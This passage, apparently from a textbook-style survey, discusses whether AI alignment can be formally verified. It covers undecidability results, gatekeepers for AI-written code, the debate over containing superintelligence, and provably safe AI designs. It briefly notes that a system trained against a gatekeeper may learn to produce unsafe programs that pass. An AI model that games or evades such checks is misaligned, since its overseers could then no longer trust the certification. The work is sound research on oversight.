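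If giving no output counts as failing, we can build a system that first runs a program T and gives accepted outputs only after T stops. This system fails exactly when T never stops, so no program can confirm every failure. No program can confirm every pass either, because a passing system has to be right on infinitely many inputs.

Melo and colleagues' formal proof works only if a system that never answers counts as failing. They convert the question of whether a program M halts on input i into a question about a new system, which simulates M on i and has the required property only if M halts. If M never halts, the new system never answers, and the proof requires that it lack the property. If never answering counts as passing, the construction has to be reversed, so that the new system gives a failing answer once M halts.

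Pérez-Acle proves a general version for rules about a program's visible behaviour. A program that never visibly does anything either complies with the rule or violates it. No method can confirm every program in the same category as this one, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

### Does guaranteed halting help?

Melo and colleagues claim that alignment becomes decidable if the system always halts. Halting does guarantee that J has an output to judge, but there may still be infinitely many inputs. Here is a sorting program that always halts. Given a list of n items, it does the following:

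1. Check whether each even number from 4 to n is the sum of two primes.
2. If they all are, return the sorted list.
3. If any isn't, return the sorted list with an extra 0 at the end.

This program satisfies the sorting judge exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle notes that nobody knows of a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program sorts any list that fits in a real computer. But a verifier that could determine whether the program sorts every list would settle the conjecture.

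We can replace the first step with any program T. On an input of size n, the system runs T for n steps, then gives a rejected output if T has stopped and an accepted output if it hasn't. The system always halts, and it passes exactly when T never stops. A verifier that was right about every halting system would therefore solve the halting problem. This argument works for any judge that rejects at least one output on every input, as the sorting judge does.

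The claim does hold for some very permissive judges, though few useful judges are this permissive. Melo and colleagues require only that J reject at least one input-output pair. If J can reject outputs only for a single known input, a verifier can run the halting system on that input and check the result.

What does suffice is a system that always halts and has finitely many possible inputs. Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network whose input is always L bits long. A program can run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output with J. If each character takes 8 bits and the program makes a billion checks per second, the time needed is:

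| Length of input | Number of inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 2³² | 4.3 seconds |
| 8 characters | 2⁶⁴ | 585 years |
| 10 characters | 2⁸⁰ | 38 million years |

Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, which is optimistic unless the designers have millions of such computers. They also mention a shortcut for common neural networks, which divide their inputs into regions and compute a linear formula within each. A program can check a whole region at once, though a large network may have an enormous number of regions.

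### Rules that finite evidence can confirm

Some rules do allow a program to confirm compliance. Pérez-Acle shows that a rule about visible behaviour is of this kind exactly when a program can list a set of finite records such that every program whose behaviour starts with one of them complies, and no other program does. Each record covers only finitely many inputs. For example:

| Rule | Can a program confirm compliance? | Reason |
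|---|---|---|
| Calls the audit system on input 0 | yes | once the call happens, nothing can undo it |
| Never opens the safe | no | the next step may open it |
| Answers every customer | no | a finite record covers finitely many customers |

Pérez-Acle advises people who want confirmable rules to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. This can conflict with the intended objective. The strict log-in rule in "Choosing what the judge is shown" required the system to log in before reading anything, so it wrongly rejected a system that did neither. For a single fixed input, a program can confirm compliance with that rule by waiting for the login. The corrected rule also accepts a system that does nothing, so compliance with it is not confirmable.

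### Time limits

A time limit makes all these rules decidable, because we can run the program in isolation until the limit. A faster checker would have to predict the result from the program's text, and Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this quickly for every program.

The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts. The program runs the checker on its own text, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the verdict arrives with enough time left for the program to act on it, it is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly as long as the time limit, allowing for the overhead of running one program inside another. In Pérez-Acle's tests, this program was a few hundred characters long, whatever the time limit.

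The finite memory of real computers doesn't make it much easier to prove that a system always satisfies its judge. A program with m bits of memory must stop or repeat an earlier state within 2^m steps, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. But a checker that is always right about such programs needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them, and about as much memory as the programs it checks.

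These limits apply only to checkers that must give the right answer for every program. They don't restrict a checker's average running time, and a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can be much faster.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper doesn't need the right verdict on every program. It needs a set A that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In Pérez-Acle's notation:

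O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Here O contains the programs the gatekeeper must admit, and P contains all programs that comply with the rule. If membership in A is decidable, the gatekeeper can always answer. For example, if it only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise those programs from their text and refuse everything else.

Linux uses this approach for extensions to its core. A checker called the eBPF verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe, so it refuses some safe ones too. Every sound checker of this general kind must refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for evidence that would make the checker certify it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound checker can't certify this program, because the program would then find the evidence and open the safe. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays closed,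 but the checker never admits the program.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often such problems arise by chance, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour the researchers' methods could not determine.

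The confidentiality rule required a program to publish the same report for either value of a secret. Tests with a time limit wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that complied, and longer tests didn't remove this kind of error. The wrongly rejected programs published the same endless report at a different speed for each value of the secret, so whenever the test stopped, one report was longer than the other.

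Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. That is reassuring if nothing selects programs for their ability to pass. But a system trained against the gatekeeper is rewarded for every unsafe program that passes, so its programs may come to resemble the designed ones more than the typical ones.

### Sound, complete and fast

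Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a verifier can't be sound, complete and fast at once. "Fast" here means that its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of these are possible together:

| What the verifier achieves | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sound and complete | speed | a solver that works through every case |
| sound and fast | completeness | a method that certifies only when a rough estimate is good enough |
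| complete and fast | soundness | a program that certifies everything |

One of Agarwal's two arguments is about computational complexity. Finding an input on which a common kind of neural network breaks a simple rule is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. A sound, complete and fast verifier would solve it in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P equals NP. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow verifier that is sound and complete.

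The other argument is statistical. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them even though only one is aligned. Agarwal gives the example of a system that receives a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is greater than a parameter θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests only other inputs has to certify both or neither.

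But a verifier receives the whole system, and θ is this system's only parameter, so the verifier can always get the right answer by comparing θ with 0.05. Even a verifier that can only test inputs can test 0.05, which gives the right answer unless θ is exactly 0.05. The statistical argument therefore limits only verifiers that treat the system as a black box. If P equalled NP, a verifier given a network of the kind above and a simple rule about a bounded range of inputs could use the parameters to find any violation in polynomial time. This contradicts Agarwal's claim that the barrier would remain even if P equalled NP.

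The conclusion that no verifier has all three qualities holds without the statistical argument, because it requires only that no sound and complete verifier is fast. Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* derives the same conflict from computability and complexity alone. Like Agarwal's complexity argument, this argument concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular system is hard to verify.

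### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that Melo and colleagues' restriction to finite systems that halt isn't enough. A program can check a fixed, finite configuration by going through all its possibilities. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can confirm every statement that is true of all finite configurations. Designers deploying one system on known hardware don't need such a general guarantee, but Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI system that rewrites itself may turn into any configuration.

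He then considers whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. For a fixed procedure that rewrites programs, the question is whether a given program's safety status will be the same after the rewrite. If the procedure makes some safe programs unsafe, and a program that never answers is unsafe both before and after the rewrite, Rice's theorem applies here too, so no program can answer the question correctly for every system.

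He concludes from this that lasting certification is possible only for systems that eventually stop changing what they compute. That doesn't follow, because a question can be undecidable for systems in general and still have an easy proof for a particular system. Suppose the system with the cat-image filter from "Using the judge to block outputs" replaces its neural network whenever it rewrites itself, but leaves the filter in place. If each network halts, every version still gives a number between 0 and 1, although each may compute a different function.

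### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

An earlier dispute centred on the same distinction. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a program that runs a given program T on an input I and then harms people. It harms them if and only if T stops on I, so no checker can correctly predict harm for every program and input.

To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume that it must be able to simulate any program on any input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to allow it to act. They say a checker would at best have a small but positive error rate.

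A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepted the theorem but pointed out that engineers want to know about particular programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet we can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, we can prove that a program written to print one sentence and stop will do so. CSER added that designers could build a highly capable AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

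This counters the claim that safety proofs are impossible, but the design condition would restrict many useful AI agents. These agents write and run code, so they can run almost any program. Their designers would have to remove that ability or restrict it, for example with a time limit. CSER also acknowledges that a program's consequences may be very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem shows that predicting them is impossible.

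Designers can avoid the prediction problem by checking actions as they happen. In Alfonseca and colleagues' example, a filter can block the harmful action if the program attempts it, without having to determine whether T will stop. This requires a judge that recognises the action and a fallback that is still safe at that point (see "Using the judge to block outputs").

### Systems designed for proof

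Designers can build a system from parts that make the proof easy, instead of training it first and then looking for a proof. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a few components that have the required property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if p and q are numbers between 0 and 1, so are 1 − p, pq and (p + q)/2. Any system that starts with such numbers and combines them only with these operations will output a number in that range. We can build infinitely many systems this way, and the same short argument covers them all. This works because the property is simple, whereas no known set of operations preserves a property like "gives good medical advice".

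*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware should refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s, in which the computer checks a program's proof before running it. As with other certificates, the check takes little computation, and it works even if the program comes from an AI system that nobody trusts.

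They expect AI systems to discover useful algorithms and then write them as ordinary programs with proofs. They think the programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of systems such as language models seem too messy to verify. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the hardware doesn't run a program without a known proof, even if the program is safe.

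Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model

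The evidence can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, rather than a proof that none can occur. For example, if two detectors each miss at most one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle at most one time in a million. This calculation requires evidence that the failures are independent, since detectors can share weaknesses just as model judges do.

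Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. A million miles of safe driving is good evidence that a self-driving car is safe only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may drive more aggressively once they get used to self-driving cars. A world model can include that possibility explicitly. Ideally, it should allow for more than could really happen, like the "demonic" judge in "Judging sensor readings and actuator commands".

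### Doubts about guaranteed safety

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if people could build a safe general AI system, they could not prove it safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that such a system would stay close to its original goal, except for an imaginary system that needs infeasible amounts of computation. Goertzel adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

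The objection about physics applies to any proof about events in the world, because such a proof depends on a model of the world. For the safe following distance, though, the assumptions about drivers will probably fail long before the physics does. A proof about which outputs a program can return depends much less on such a model, which is one reason proofs about software are further advanced than proofs about what the software causes.

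Provable systems may also be too limited. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, while problems like epidemics and poverty don't allow such restrictions. Tegmark and Omohundro propose letting unrestricted AI systems make the discoveries and then converting the results into provable programs. But some abilities may be hard to convert. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI safety researchers, gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how she recognises her mother.

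All of these proposals also need a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of writing it, with help from AI. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to write, such as "nobody can access this computer without valid credentials", and postponing ones like "don't drive humanity extinct". Their method would prove that a system satisfies its judge function, but someone would still have to solve the problems in "Turning a word such as 'harm' into a computable condition".

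### Proofs about neural networks

Most current AI systems contain neural networks that nobody designed with proofs in mind. Researchers can still prove some properties of small ones. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. For a fixed pattern of which units have positive inputs, the whole network is a linear formula, so a program can check whether a simple rule holds for every network input that produces that pattern. But a network with 30 units can have up to 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion.

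Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou can give a definite answer without checking every pattern separately, although their running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Agarwal describes them as practical for moderately sized networks, such as controllers embedded in machines.

A faster method calculates a range for each unit. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two units that both output x. The network's output is 1 plus the first unit minus the second, which always equals 1. The method uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it calculates a range of 0 to 2 for the output. It therefore can't prove that the output is at least 0.5.

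If we split the inputs at x = 0.5, each unit's range is half as wide. The method then bounds the output between 0.5 and 1.5 in both halves, which proves the rule. Splitting can make such methods more precise, but large networks may need a huge number of pieces.

Agarwal tried the range method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The rule was that the output should be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of the square formed by these inputs, but reached no conclusion for areas covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation that a verifier can't be sound, complete and fast at the same time.

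The experiment is weak evidence for that. The network is so small that splitting the square or using a complete solver might have settled the question. The network also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square, in which case a verifier would be right not to certify it.

The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledged in 2025 that formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. One obstacle is the size of these systems. Another is that a solver can only check a rule written as a formula about the network's outputs, such as "at least 0.5", and nobody has such a formula for "harmless". If the judge is itself a language model, a proof would have to cover both networks.

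The *Singapore Consensus* suggests proving properties of other parts of the system, including the code an AI system writes, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model. The masking proof in "Using the judge to block outputs" is an example, because it concerns the filter and not the network inside it.
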